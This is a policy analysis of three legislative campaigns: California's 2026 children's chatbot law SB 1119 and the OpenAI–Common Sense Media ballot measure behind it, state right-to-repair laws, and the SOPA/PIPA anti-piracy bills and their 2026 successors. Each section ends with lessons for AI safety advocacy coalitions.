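Proponents of an ordinary law needed 546,651 valid signatures to put it on California's November 2026 ballot, or 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. A constitutional amendment needed 8%, or 874,641. The state had until 25 June to decide which measures had qualified. A 2014 law lets proponents withdraw a measure until it qualifies, even if they have already collected the signatures. They can therefore bargain with legislators, offering to withdraw the measure if an acceptable bill becomes law.

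Legislators have a reason to accept a deal with a ballot measure's proponents, because they generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed without another public vote. But proponents need money to make the threat of a measure credible. They usually pay people to gather signatures and then have to fund a campaign. In 2020 Uber, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million on a successful measure exempting them from a state employment law, according to CalMatters (2026).

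The veto bargaining model shows how such a threat can work. The reluctant governor's ideal was 3, and he would sign any bill up to 6 because the alternative was no law. Suppose a ballot measure at 9 has a one in three chance of passing. If he signs nothing, the outcome will be 4 away from his ideal on average, so he will accept a bill as strict as 7. A moderate measure can have the opposite effect. If voters are certain to pass one at 5, the outcome will be only 2 away from his ideal even if he signs nothing, so he will refuse any bill above 5.

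### The rival measures and their merger

Common Sense Media proposed its measure, the California Kids AI Safety Act, soon after the veto. It would have barred minors from chatbots capable of erotic conversation and banned students' smartphones in schools. In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated SB 243. Under both measures, the one with more yes votes would prevail, so OpenAI could defeat the stricter one without persuading anyone to vote no on a child-safety measure. Critics called OpenAI's proposal a manipulative attempt to block stronger rules.

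On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI accepted independent audits, age checks, limits on advertising and a ban on chatbots simulating romantic relationships with children. Common Sense Media gave up the smartphone ban and the ban on chatbots capable of erotic talk. It also gave up a clause letting families sue AI companies, according to a news report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. According to two unnamed people cited in the same report, OpenAI would contribute at least $10 million, about $11 for each signature required.

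Sources disagree about whether the joint measure would have amended state law or the constitution. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative to regulate* describes an amendment to state law. CalMatters reports a constitutional amendment, and the signature requirement it gives, 874,641, is the one for constitutional amendments. Padilla called the merger a significant breakthrough, but he objected that an amendment would be too hard to revise later and wanted the legislature to act instead.

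Other children's groups were more hostile. Two of them said the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort, and the measure did not reach the November ballot.

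### The law that replaced it

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks meanwhile took the subject back to the legislature. Their bill, SB 1119, drew on the framework of the merged measure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Common Sense Media endorsed the effort on 26 March in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026). Encode, which had sponsored both of Wiener's AI safety bills, and the Los Angeles school district also supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended.

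The July version of the bill required audits every year and allowed punitive damages, but the final version requires audits every two years and allows only actual damages. The final version also replaces a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, which business groups had called too subjective, with a ban on disproportionate praise or flattery. In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "strongly supports" the bill. The Assembly passed it 64 to 4 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

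The table compares the vetoed bill with the law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | SB 1119, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access for under-18s | Only if the chatbot is "not foreseeably capable" of listed behaviour | Allowed if the company takes reasonable measures to prevent listed behaviour |
| Listed behaviour | Six kinds | Fourteen kinds, including simulated romance and claims to be human |
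| Age checks | From 2027, companies must reasonably determine that a user is not a child | Companies use an age signal from the device or app store, or treat all users as children |
| Risk assessment | None | Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Default settings | None | One hour per session, two hours a day, no notifications and no lasting memory, unless a parent changes them |
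| Children's data | No rules in the final text | No sale, and limits on targeted advertising |
| Independent audit | None | By 2029, then every two years |
| Lawsuits by families | Allowed | Allowed for actual harm from breaches of certain duties |

SB 1119 is weaker than the vetoed bill on the point Newsom had objected to. It lets a company offer children a chatbot that might harm them if the company has taken reasonable measures to prevent the harm. The law is stronger on most other points. It imposes many more duties on companies, and prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

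The audits are the most notable addition. Early versions of SB 243 had also required them, but legislators removed the requirement after companies warned about the cost and the disclosure of confidential information, according to a TechNet letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Until 2032, SB 1119 requires audits only for companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must send a summary of each audit to the attorney general, who can demand the full report if he has cause. The auditors will have to join AB 1405's state register, whose rules apply from 2029, according to Mondaq. Because the register became law in the same session, supporters of SB 1119 could answer the complaint that nobody could say who was a qualified auditor.

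The final law kept the private right of action, although the merged ballot measure had dropped it. No other new AI or privacy law from that session included one, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Families can sue over failures in crisis support, default settings and the prevention of harmful replies, but not over a missing audit. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

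SB 1119 leaves families worse off in one respect. SB 243 lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, but SB 1119 removes that law's special duties towards minors and requires proof of actual harm for claims under its own duties. This also seems to leave a gap, because the old duties end when SB 1119 takes effect in January 2027 and most of the new ones don't start until July.

The veto of AB 1064 did not stop New York legislators from using its language in a bill that passed there in 2026. AB 1064 had taken its definition of a companion chatbot from an earlier New York law. Two children's groups told the California committee they would support SB 1119 if its authors borrowed from the 2026 New York bill.

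### How much the ballot threat mattered

Newsom promised another bill in his veto message, before Common Sense Media proposed its ballot measure, so the campaign cannot be why he wanted one. It also doesn't easily explain why he signed the bill, because by September 2026 no measure was pending and the next regular chance to put one to voters was in November 2028. The threat of the merged measure didn't force legislators to let families sue, because that measure didn't include a right to sue.

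The campaign explains OpenAI's behaviour better. The company's lobbyists had fought AB 1064, and in December 2025 the company was proposing little more than existing law. A month later it publicly accepted audits and a ban on simulated romance, which made it awkward for OpenAI to oppose the same ideas in the legislature. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI cited its work on the ballot measure as part of its record on youth safety. The negotiations also gave legislators a draft framework that a leading developer had already endorsed.

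But OpenAI had other reasons to change its position. EPIC reported that by March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. Forty-two state attorneys general had written to AI companies in December 2025, urging safeguards that included independent audits. OpenAI had also introduced its own parental controls and teen settings. A law requiring similar features would therefore cost it less, and would also bind its competitors.

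The lawsuits also put pressure on legislators, who named SB 1119 "Adam's Law". Adam Raine's parents publicly supported the bill. Their lawsuit alone can't explain why Newsom changed his mind, because they had sued before he vetoed AB 1064. The later cases may have made another veto harder to defend.

Concern for children crossed party lines. Republican Assemblymember Kate Sanchez voted against AB 1064 in June 2025, voted for the narrower version that September and then co-authored SB 1119. Opposition in the Senate fell from six votes to none. Bipartisan support made the bill easier to pass, but AB 1064 had also passed by large majorities, and Newsom still vetoed it. Public opinion is harder to assess. OpenAI's decision to prepare a rival measure suggests it thought voters might approve the strict one. Polls had not helped the Teamsters' truck bills, but the Teamsters were not threatening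 to put those bills on the ballot.

The best explanation for Newsom's signature is that the new bill changed AB 1064's central test, which removed his objection. SB 947 also dropped what he disliked and became stricter elsewhere. The lawsuits and the ballot campaign probably had more effect on how much else the new law could contain, because they weakened opposition from the company with the best-known chatbot.

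### What an AI safety coalition could copy

A safety coalition could propose a ballot measure, as some people already have. CalMatters reported in January 2026 on a proposed initiative that would let a state commission slow or stop AI development if it suspected a catastrophic risk. Two other proposed initiatives, on companies that convert from nonprofits, would create a commission that could shut down models. None of the three has become law. The poll showing 62% support for SB 1047 suggests that such a measure could be popular, but a coalition would need perhaps $10 million to make the threat credible and much more to win. Developers could respond with a milder measure of their own, as OpenAI did. Common Sense Media's experience suggests that a coalition that accepts a developer's money may have to give up the clauses the developer fears most.

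The coalition could not bring similar lawsuits because the disasters that SB 1047 addressed had not happened, whereas Raine's parents could point to a particular product and a particular child. The cyberattacks of 2026 come closer to providing such a case, but their victims were mostly institutions. Safety groups can still work with children's organisations, as Encode did on SB 1119, but legislators who vote to protect children from chatbots may not support rules on biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

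The change in drafting would help a bill on frontier AI less than it might seem. SB 1047 already prohibited releasing a model only if the risk was "unreasonable", a standard closer to SB 1119's than to AB 1064's, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. The audit rules are easier to copy. SB 1119 starts with the largest companies, gives them until 2029 and relies on a register of auditors that the state is already setting up. A frontier AI bill could do the same, although a two-year audit cycle may be too slow for models that change every few months.

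## The right to repair, rejected for years in many states

Campaigners for a right to repair electronics waited eight years for their first law, compared with the eleven months Common Sense Media waited for a second bill on children's chatbots to become law. The earliest American right-to-repair bill dates from 2014, according to iFixit's *Texas Is Fixin' to Fix Repair*, and no state had a law until New York's governor signed one in December 2022. Most of the earlier bills died in committee, so supporters had few recorded votes to build on, and no governor had told them in a veto message what to change.

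### What the bills require

Manufacturers often supply manuals, spare parts and diagnostic software only to repair shops they have authorised. A right-to-repair bill requires them to offer the same things to owners and independent shops on "fair and reasonable terms". Under the Kansas Legislature's *Kansas digital right-to-repair act* (2026), for example, a manufacturer must sell parts on the same terms as it gives authorised shops, and must provide manuals free unless the customer wants a printed copy. The manufacturer doesn't have to create anything new, and if it does all its repairs in-house and shares nothing with outside shops, it doesn't have to supply independent shops.

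Manufacturers had a commercial reason to object. Companies such as Apple had effectively monopolised the repair of their devices by restricting access to parts and manuals, according to The Markup's *How Big Tech Rewrote the Nation’s First Cellphone Repair Law* (2023). Authorised shops often did only a few kinds of repair, so many customers had to buy a new device or live with a broken one.

In public, manufacturers raised concerns about intellectual property, safety and hacking. Dusty Brighton of the Repair Done Right Coalition, an industry group, said New York's bill would force companies to give proprietary information to "unvetted and untrained repair shops", Government Technology reported. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, examined the cybersecurity argument in a 2021 report to Congress and found "scant evidence" for it.

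### A small coalition with a ready text

The campaign's main organiser is the Repair Association, which began in 2013 as the Digital Right to Repair Coalition. It publishes a model bill, and by April 2021 legislators in 32 states had started work on bills that used its templates, according to *Right to Repair Legislation* (2021), a note by the law firm Butler Snow. Consumer Reports' *Model State Right-to-Repair Law* (2018, updated December 2020) covers the same documents, parts and tools. Other allies include the consumer network PIRG, farmers, conservation groups and iFixit, a company that publishes repair guides and sells parts. In *Right to Repair Act* (2025), FTC chair Khan gave legislators another draft.

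The coalition had little money. Vice's *Apple Is Lobbying Against Your Right to Repair iPhones* used state records to compare spending on lobbyists in New York from January to April 2017. The bill's opponents spent $366,634, while the coalition, the only organisation publicly lobbying for it, spent $5,042. This ratio of 73 to 1 exaggerates the gap because, as 9to5Mac pointed out, the larger figure covers everything those companies lobbied on. Apple's contract with its lobbying firm, for instance, also covered tax and environmental policy. Even so, the $9,000 Apple paid that firm each month was more than the coalition spent in all four months.

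Counts of the failed bills are patchy. The newsletter Fight to Repair reported that more than 100 had died by June 2022, typically in closed committee sessions, or roughly a dozen a year since 2014. According to Boing Boing's *New York passed the nation's first right to repair law* (2022), legislators in 41 states besides New York introduced similar bills in 2022. None of those bills produced an electronics repair law before New York passed its own.

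New York's bills failed in 2015 and 2016. Neil Breslin remained the Senate author, but the Assembly author changed from Donna Lupardo to Patricia Fahy. NYPIRG, the state branch of PIRG, supported the bills both times. The campaign therefore continued after losing its first Assembly author, much as the physicians' lobby found a new author for its California bill on health care investors.

### New York's late changes

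Fahy and Breslin made large concessions before the legislature voted in June 2022. They excluded home appliances, farm equipment and police radios, among other things, to concentrate on small electronics. Fahy thought this would still give consumers most of the benefit, and iFixit's data supported her. Eight of the ten devices New Yorkers most often tried to repair in 2020 were small consumer electronics. The Senate passed the bill 59 to 4 and the Assembly 145 to 1. Breslin said manufacturers' lobbyists had told him privately that they hadn't expected it to pass.

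In July and August, Apple, IBM and TechNet asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill. When she didn't do so immediately, TechNet sent her an edited version. Hochul's office showed it to repair advocates, who passed it to Fahy's staff. The staff consulted the FTC, and Dan Salsburg, a lawyer there, replied that the edits would let manufacturers keep control of the repair market. Hochul adopted many of them anyway, some word for word.

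| Change requested by TechNet | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cover only devices made after mid-2023 | No help with devices people already owned |
| Exclude products sold only under business or government contracts | Firms that repair data centre equipment gain nothing |
| Exclude printed circuit boards | Manufacturers needn't sell them to independent shops |
| Allow pre-assembled parts where separate ones might be unsafe | A customer who needs a battery may have to buy other components with it |
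| Drop the duty to help reset security locks | A lock can prevent a repair |
| Allow repair tools that work only with the manufacturer's parts | The manufacturer keeps control over which parts shops use |
| Make independent shops give customers a notice about warranty law | Shops have an extra duty |

Hochul said the original bill had "technical issues that could put safety and security at risk", according to Engadget's *New York's governor signs watered-down right-to-repair bill*. She signed it in December 2022, after lawmakers agreed to the changes, and signed the amendments on 3 March 2023. The finished law also exempts home alarm systems, SecurityInfoWatch (2023) reported.

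Emails and drafts show that TechNet's wording reached Hochul's office before it appeared in the law. This is much stronger evidence of lobbyists' influence than there is for her 2026 veto of the AI warning bill, where she used the same phrase as the bill's opponents. Both chambers had passed the repair bill by far more than two thirds, but Fahy and Breslin still accepted the changes, as the sponsors of New York's frontier AI law would also do in 2025. The industry made most of its gains without a veto, so a study that counted only vetoed bills would miss them.

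Fahy hoped that even a weakened law would help campaigns elsewhere. Mia Gregerson, who was sponsoring a repair bill in Washington State, told the news outlet Grist that New York's law "gives us something to work from". Washington has since passed its own repair law.

### California and Apple

In California, Susan Eggman had worked on right to repair for six years by the time her bill SB 244 reached the Assembly in 2023, according to PhoneArena's *Apple makes a U-turn by supporting the Right to Repair Act* (2023). On 22 August, Apple urged legislators to pass the bill in its letter *SB 244 (Eggman)* (2023). A year earlier, the company had asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's bill.

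By then, New York and Minnesota had passed electronics laws, so Apple would have to supply parts and manuals whatever California did. Apple had also begun renting repair tools to customers in 2022, which made it harder to argue that owners couldn't safely do the work. The digital rights group EFF reported that Apple supported SB 244 on condition that the bill still required repair shops to tell customers when they used parts that weren't genuine or new.

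The most likely reason California's bill succeeded is that laws elsewhere had made it easier to accept. Apple's support probably also made it easier to sign, but the Senate had already passed it 38 to 0 in May, three months before Apple's letter, according to a news report republished by TechYes. A new governor doesn't explain the success either, because Newsom had been in office since 2019.

Six months after changing its position, Apple opposed a stronger bill in Oregon, according to 404 Media's *Apple Is Lobbying Against Right to Repair*. The bill restricted parts pairing, in which a manufacturer uses software to tie a component to one device, so that a replacement may not work properly without the manufacturer's approval. Apple said the bill would force it to allow parts "of unknown origin". Oregon passed a law anyway. Apple had accepted a duty close to what it was already doing but opposed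 one that would have changed its business. This is also a reason for caution about AI companies' support for particular safety bills.

### Nine state laws and what they contain

By July 2026, 13 states had right-to-repair laws, covering products from wheelchairs to tractors, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026). Nine had laws on consumer electronics: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Texas and Washington. Legislators in 22 states introduced more than 50 repair bills that year, according to a PIRG count reported in Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026).

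Some of the later laws go further than New York's. Colorado's 2024 law bans parts pairing, though a later amendment exempts quantum computers, according to Compliance & Risks' *State by State Comparison Right to Repair Legislation Across the US* (2026). Connecticut's law includes home appliances and requires manufacturers to keep parts available for three or five years, depending on the product's price, CT Mirror reported. A standalone electronics repair bill failed in Connecticut in 2023, but the legislature later passed repair requirements as part of a wider consumer bill.

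Texas and Kansas passed weaker laws. The Texas legislature approved its bill with no votes against, but it covers only devices first sold there from 1 September 2026 and exempts game consoles and large appliances, according to KERA News' *New Texas laws expand repair rights, regulate solar sellers and recognize gold* (2026). Manufacturers have up to a year after a device goes on sale to provide parts, and may require an internet connection or remote approval for a part to work, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026).

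A House committee introduced the Kansas bill at the request of Garmin, a maker of navigation devices and the only organisation to testify in favour, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Note on House Bill No. 2700* (2026). Dealers of John Deere farm machinery opposed the bill while negotiating an amendment, and the final law exempts tractors. The bill passed the House with 122 votes and became law in April 2026.

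Kansas's law has the same $50 minimum price, one-year delay and remote approval clause as Texas's, so its drafters probably borrowed from Texas. It also contains several of the changes TechNet had won in New York. It exempts certain circuit boards, lets manufacturers sell batteries pre-assembled with other parts, and applies only to devices that reach the market from July 2027. The exemptions spread between states along with the right to repair, so a count of state laws overstates the campaign's success. Kansas counts toward the total even though no repair group testified for its bill.

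The Repair Association has had to decide whether to include such exemptions in its model bill. Its November 2024 template included some that were "already in statute in multiple states", according to its summary (The Repair Association, 2024). Including them may make a bill easier to pass, but it also gives opponents something to cite. When Rhode Island considered a bill in 2025, the engine makers' representative referred legislators to the model legislation while asking them to narrow the bill (Hanz, 2025, *Written Testimony of the Truck and Engine Manufacturers Association*).

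The 2027 template is broader and removes the exclusions for vehicles, farm machinery and medical equipment, according to The Repair Association's *Right to Repair Legislation*. It would require manufacturers to keep parts available for ten years after they stop making a product, and legislators could choose to let individuals sue. It also keeps the ban on parts pairing. The association has won nine laws and is in a position to ask for more than it expects to get, though the new text has not yet been tested in any state.

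### Defending and enforcing the laws

Lobbying continued after the law passed. Thubron reports in *Colorado's landmark right-to-repair law faces pushback from tech giants* that Cisco and IBM supported a 2026 Colorado bill to exempt information technology used in "critical infrastructure", a term that opponents said could cover ordinary servers and routers. PIRG, iFixit and the Repair Association testified against the bill. The Senate passed it, but a House committee killed it by 7 votes to 4 on 27 April, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026). The repair groups now had the advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found defenders of existing policy to have, and the companies had to win at every stage to change the law.

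Enforcement is a bigger weakness. In Texas, Connecticut and Kansas, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Kansas gives a company 30 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. Karl Bode wrote in Techdirt in August 2026 that he had yet to see any state enforce a right-to-repair law. The first lawsuits in Colorado came from Acme Revival, a business that connects customers with repair technicians. It sued three equipment makers for allegedly withholding parts and manuals, Bode writes in *Repair stories*. Acme Revival stood to gain customers, so it had a reason to pay for a lawsuit when the state had not brought one.

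### How much of this AI safety groups could copy

The campaign shows that a coalition can beat much richer opponents if it can cheaply keep a bill in circulation for years. But it isn't evidence that such coalitions usually win, because a poorly funded campaign that failed everywhere would have attracted far less attention. Repair advocates also had advantages that groups worried about a future catastrophe mostly lack.

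Nearly everyone has owned a broken device. The Repair Association, an advocacy group, says 84% of Americans support right-to-repair laws, and near-unanimous votes in several legislatures suggest that few voters strongly oppose them. SB 1047 also polled well, but few respondents could have had personal experience of the harm it addressed. The AI cyberattacks of 2026 gave safety groups real incidents to cite, though legislators may respond only with rules on hacking.

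Repair shops and parts sellers also profit directly from a right-to-repair law. By Olson's reasoning, this gives them a motive to lobby that doesn't depend on donors. The closest equivalent in AI is the new profession of auditors, who would gain customers if audits became compulsory. Insurers and security firms might benefit too. But the auditing profession is still small and depends on developers for work. Independent repair shops had less to lose by opposing manufacturers, who were already refusing to supply them.

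Manufacturers drew some allies away from the campaign. According to EFF, John Deere promised the Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby, that farmers would get better access to repairs, and the Farm Bureau agreed in return not to support repair legislation. AI companies could offer similar bargains to auditors or children's groups.

Safety groups can copy the drafting method more easily. They could maintain a shared bill text, revise it after each hearing, and record which exemptions opponents have won. One state's law can also have effects in other states, because a repair manual or AI safety plan that a company publishes for one state can be useful in all of them.

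The repair movement could also accept a weak first law because New York's statute still helps someone who needs a new phone screen, and other states could improve on it later. A weak law on catastrophic AI risk may establish useful reporting rules without restricting the most dangerous releases. Eight years of failed repair bills led to more discarded phones, but people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years have much less time to wait for a better law.

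## The US online piracy bills that collapsed in 2012

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate both aimed to block foreign pirate websites. Both bills collapsed very publicly in January 2012. Neither chamber voted on them, so President Obama never had to decide whether to sign one. The American film and music industries had plenty of money, but they waited 13 years after this defeat for another such bill in Congress. The repair campaign, by contrast, survived eight years of less public failures on very little money.

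### What the bills would have done

American courts have little power over websites run from abroad, so both bills targeted the American companies that these sites rely on for visitors and money. Under SOPA, which Representative Lamar Smith of Texas introduced in October 2011, the Justice Department could have sought a court order against a foreign pirate site. The order would have required internet providers to block the site, search engines to remove links to it, and payment companies and advertising networks to stop doing business with it.

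Most of the technical argument was about the blocking. The domain name system (DNS) translates a website's name into its numerical address. A provider can block a site by refusing to give out that address, but the site stays online and anyone who switches to another DNS service can still reach it. Engineers told Congress that such blocking would also conflict with work to protect the system against tampering.

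SOPA gave copyright holders a faster way to cut off a site's income. In the version Smith introduced, they could write to a payment company or advertising network, which had to drop the site unless its operator sent a counter-notice. Copyright holders needed to go to court only if the operator objected or the company refused. Opponents feared that a whole site could lose its income because one user had posted a pirated film. In December Smith narrowed the bill to foreign sites designed or operated to promote infringement.

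### A well-backed bill that had already returned once

The film and recording industries' trade associations led support for both bills. The US Chamber of Commerce, drug manufacturers and the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, joined them, and Smith published a list of 142 supporting organisations. SOPA began with 12 co-sponsors (legislators who add their names to a colleague's bill) and PIPA with 11. By January 2012 these had grown to about 30 representatives and 40 of the 100 senators, from both parties.

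Google, Mozilla, Tumblr and other internet companies opposed the bills, along with libraries, civil liberties groups and human rights organisations. Like the bills' supporters, the internet companies could afford lobbyists, and they had the usual advantage of defending existing law.

PIPA succeeded an earlier bill, the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act, which Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont had introduced in September 2010. That bill expired with the old Congress in January 2011, and Leahy introduced PIPA in May. He strengthened the new bill by letting copyright holders, as well as the attorney general, act against foreign sites. The same industries and author needed about four months to recover from this quiet failure, compared with 13 years after the public one in 2012.

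### The protest

Tumblr, Mozilla and others protested online on 16 November 2011, when a House committee held its first hearing on SOPA. In late December, Reddit users organised a boycott of GoDaddy, a company that registers website names and had supported the bill. GoDaddy withdrew its support on 23 December. It lost a net 16,191 domain names on Christmas Day but gained 20,748 on 29 December, so the boycott seems to have alarmed the company more than it hurt its business. By then, 18 of the 142 organisations had gone from Smith's list.

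The bills collapsed over ten days in January.

| Date in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Leahy proposes a study of PIPA's DNS blocking before it takes effect |
| 13 January | Smith says he will remove DNS blocking from SOPA |
| 14 January | The White House says it will not support a bill that reduces freedom of expression or harms cybersecurity |
| 17 January | Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales confirms a 24-hour blackout of the English edition, which its editors had voted for |
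| 18 January | Wikipedia goes dark, Google covers its logo with a black bar, and thousands of other sites close or display protest messages |
| 19 January | The Justice Department shuts down the file-sharing site Megaupload, and hackers attack the websites of SOPA's supporters |
| 20 January | Smith postpones SOPA, and Senate leaders postpone the vote on PIPA |

Fight for the Future, the advocacy group that organised the protest, counted more than 115,000 participating websites. More than 8 million people used Wikipedia to look up their representative. About 3 million people emailed Congress, more than 5,000 for each member, and Google collected over 4.5 million signatures on a petition. Many people will have been included in several of these counts, most of which came from the protesters' side. Even without an exact figure, legislators could see that a copyright bill had become a risk to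 them.

Several co-sponsors, including Senator Marco Rubio of Florida, dropped their support on the day of the blackout. Others said they could no longer support the bills as written. Smith postponed SOPA until there was "wider agreement on a solution", and neither bill advanced after that.

The concessions came too late. Opponents regarded Leahy's proposed study as a tactic that would let him restore DNS blocking later, and they still objected to other parts of the bills. In December, Smith's committee had voted down several amendments addressing technical problems, which gave opponents little reason to trust the next offer. The Megaupload case may also have hurt the bills, because it showed that prosecutors could already close a large site whose operators lived abroad, at least if it used American servers.

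### Where the industry went instead

Copyright holders could get some of what they wanted without Congress. The major card companies and PayPal agreed in 2011 on procedures for dropping sites that sold pirated goods, and the advertising industry later set up a programme to keep advertisements off pirate sites. Large internet providers ran a scheme from 2013 to 2017 that sent warnings to customers suspected of piracy. None of these agreements required American internet providers to block websites.

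Courts abroad did order blocking. In 2011 the English High Court told the internet provider BT to block a pirate site, and many similar orders followed. Google began blocking pirate sites through its public DNS service in Italy in 2025, and in April 2026 a Paris appeals court confirmed that French law allows such orders against DNS companies, according to the Russian report *США готовят закон о блокировке зарубежных «пиратских» сайтов* (CNews, 2026). These orders gave the industry working examples to show Congress, but also gave opponents examples of legitimate sites blocked by mistake.

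Trade talks were less productive. The United States had helped negotiate the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, but the European Parliament rejected it by 478 to 39 in July 2012, after protests across Europe. The SOPA protest had made it harder to defend such agreements as a technical matter for trade officials.

SOPA would have made unauthorised streaming a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and a narrower version of that provision became law in December 2020. The new version, by Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, made it a felony to run a commercial pirate streaming service but did not apply to ordinary users. Congress put it inside a huge spending bill, so members did not have to vote on it separately, and a count of reintroduced bills would miss it.

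### Site blocking returns to Congress

According to Van der Sar's *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*, Congress did not consider site blocking again until January 2025, when Representative Zoe Lofgren of California introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act. Tillis and other senators released their own draft that summer. On 24 September 2026, Lofgren and Tillis merged their proposals into the DEFEND IP Act. Less than two weeks earlier, Darrell Issa, a California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on intellectual property, had introduced a competing bill, the American Copyright Protection Act (ACPA).

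Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, was one of SOPA's leading critics. Issa also opposed it, and on the day of the blackout he introduced an alternative in the House that targeted pirate sites' payments and advertising but left out blocking. Lofgren's co-authors include Marsha Blackburn and Adam Schiff, now senators, who were among SOPA's first co-sponsors in the House.

The table compares SOPA as introduced with the two new bills. Van der Sar's *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* is the source for the terms of the DEFEND IP Act, and Van der Sar's *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries* is the source for most of the terms of Issa's bill. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through another computer, often in another country, which can get around a block.

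| | SOPA (2011) | ACPA (2026) | DEFEND IP Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek a blocking order | Justice Department | Copyright holders | Copyright holders |
| Internet providers | Must block | Must block | Must block if they have at least 50,000 subscribers |
| Public DNS services | Not a main target | Must block | Must block if annual revenue exceeds $100 million |
| VPNs | Not a main target | Must block if they have over 100,000 American users | Exempt if they offer nothing else |
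| Search, payment and advertising firms | Must cut off the site | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compensation for a wrongly blocked site | Only if the copyright holder knowingly misled | Up to $250,000 | None |

Both new bills are successors to SOPA by this report's definition. They share its aim and revive its most disputed remedy, blocking, but leave out its less disputed measures on payments and advertising. The private agreements may partly explain this choice, because copyright holders could already ask payment and advertising firms for help but had no similar arrangement for blocking.

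Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's press release *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) attributes the failure of earlier efforts to a lack of due process, threats to free speech and overly broad powers. The new bill, the DEFEND IP Act, requires a court order for every block and lets providers choose the method. These are real protections, but SOPA's blocking orders would also have come from a court, and only the government could have requested them, whereas any copyright holder could start a case under the new bill. The site's operator would have 20 days to respond, though a judge could act without waiting. For live sport, a copyright holder could seek an order before the match began.

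Some of the opponents are the same too. EFF, whose website carried more than a million messages to Congress in 2012, is fighting both bills. In *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill's Name*, Trendacosta (2026) links both bills directly to SOPA and warns of censorship and overblocking. In *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, Mullin (2026) argues that Issa's bill would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, says that an order against a global DNS service could make a site unreachable worldwide. Van der Sar reports that the group cited European cases in which blocking had affected hotels, telehealth programmes and a nunnery.

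The Senate version of the DEFEND IP Act was with the Judiciary Committee in late September, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it or on Issa's bill. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Issa is retiring and Tillis did not seek re-election, so two of the three main authors will not be in the next Congress. CNews reported that supporters might attach the blocking measure to a spending bill, as Tillis had done with a streaming measure.

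According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats won both chambers in November. That may not hurt the proposal, since Lofgren and two of the bill's Senate authors are Democrats. But the new majority has promised many investigations into technology companies, which may leave little time for piracy.

### Whether strong backing brought the bill back

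The film and music industries' support for anti-piracy legislation did not weaken much after 2012. Their trade associations back the DEFEND IP Act, as do the actors' and directors' unions. *Hill HJC Piracy Hearing* (McDole, 2026) shows that the US Chamber of Commerce was still pressing Congress for strong copyright enforcement in July 2026. Yet nobody reintroduced SOPA in 2013, so strong backing alone was not enough to bring the bill back.

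The reintroduction rule described earlier doesn't account for the legislator's incentives. A trade association may think another attempt is worthwhile, but it cannot introduce a bill, and a legislator who expects thousands of angry emails has a reason to refuse that the association doesn't share. Olson's argument about concentrated interests explains why the industry kept asking, but not why legislators kept refusing. California's Teamsters never had this problem, because no large group of voters was demanding driverless trucks.

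Fear of another protest probably explains only part of the delay. Foreign courts and private agreements gave the industry some of what it wanted, which made a new American law less valuable to it. Legal streaming services also gave viewers an easier alternative to piracy. These changes happened over the same years, so one can't say how soon the bill would have returned without them. Still, PIPA's quick return in 2011 suggests that the protest mattered a great deal.

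### How long the memory lasts

Legislators may have overestimated the electoral danger. Smith and Leahy both kept their seats until they retired, and Blackburn and Schiff were both later elected to the Senate. The protest gave voters a reason to be angry about one bill ten months before an election, but the bill collapsed within two days, which left voters with little to punish anyone for.

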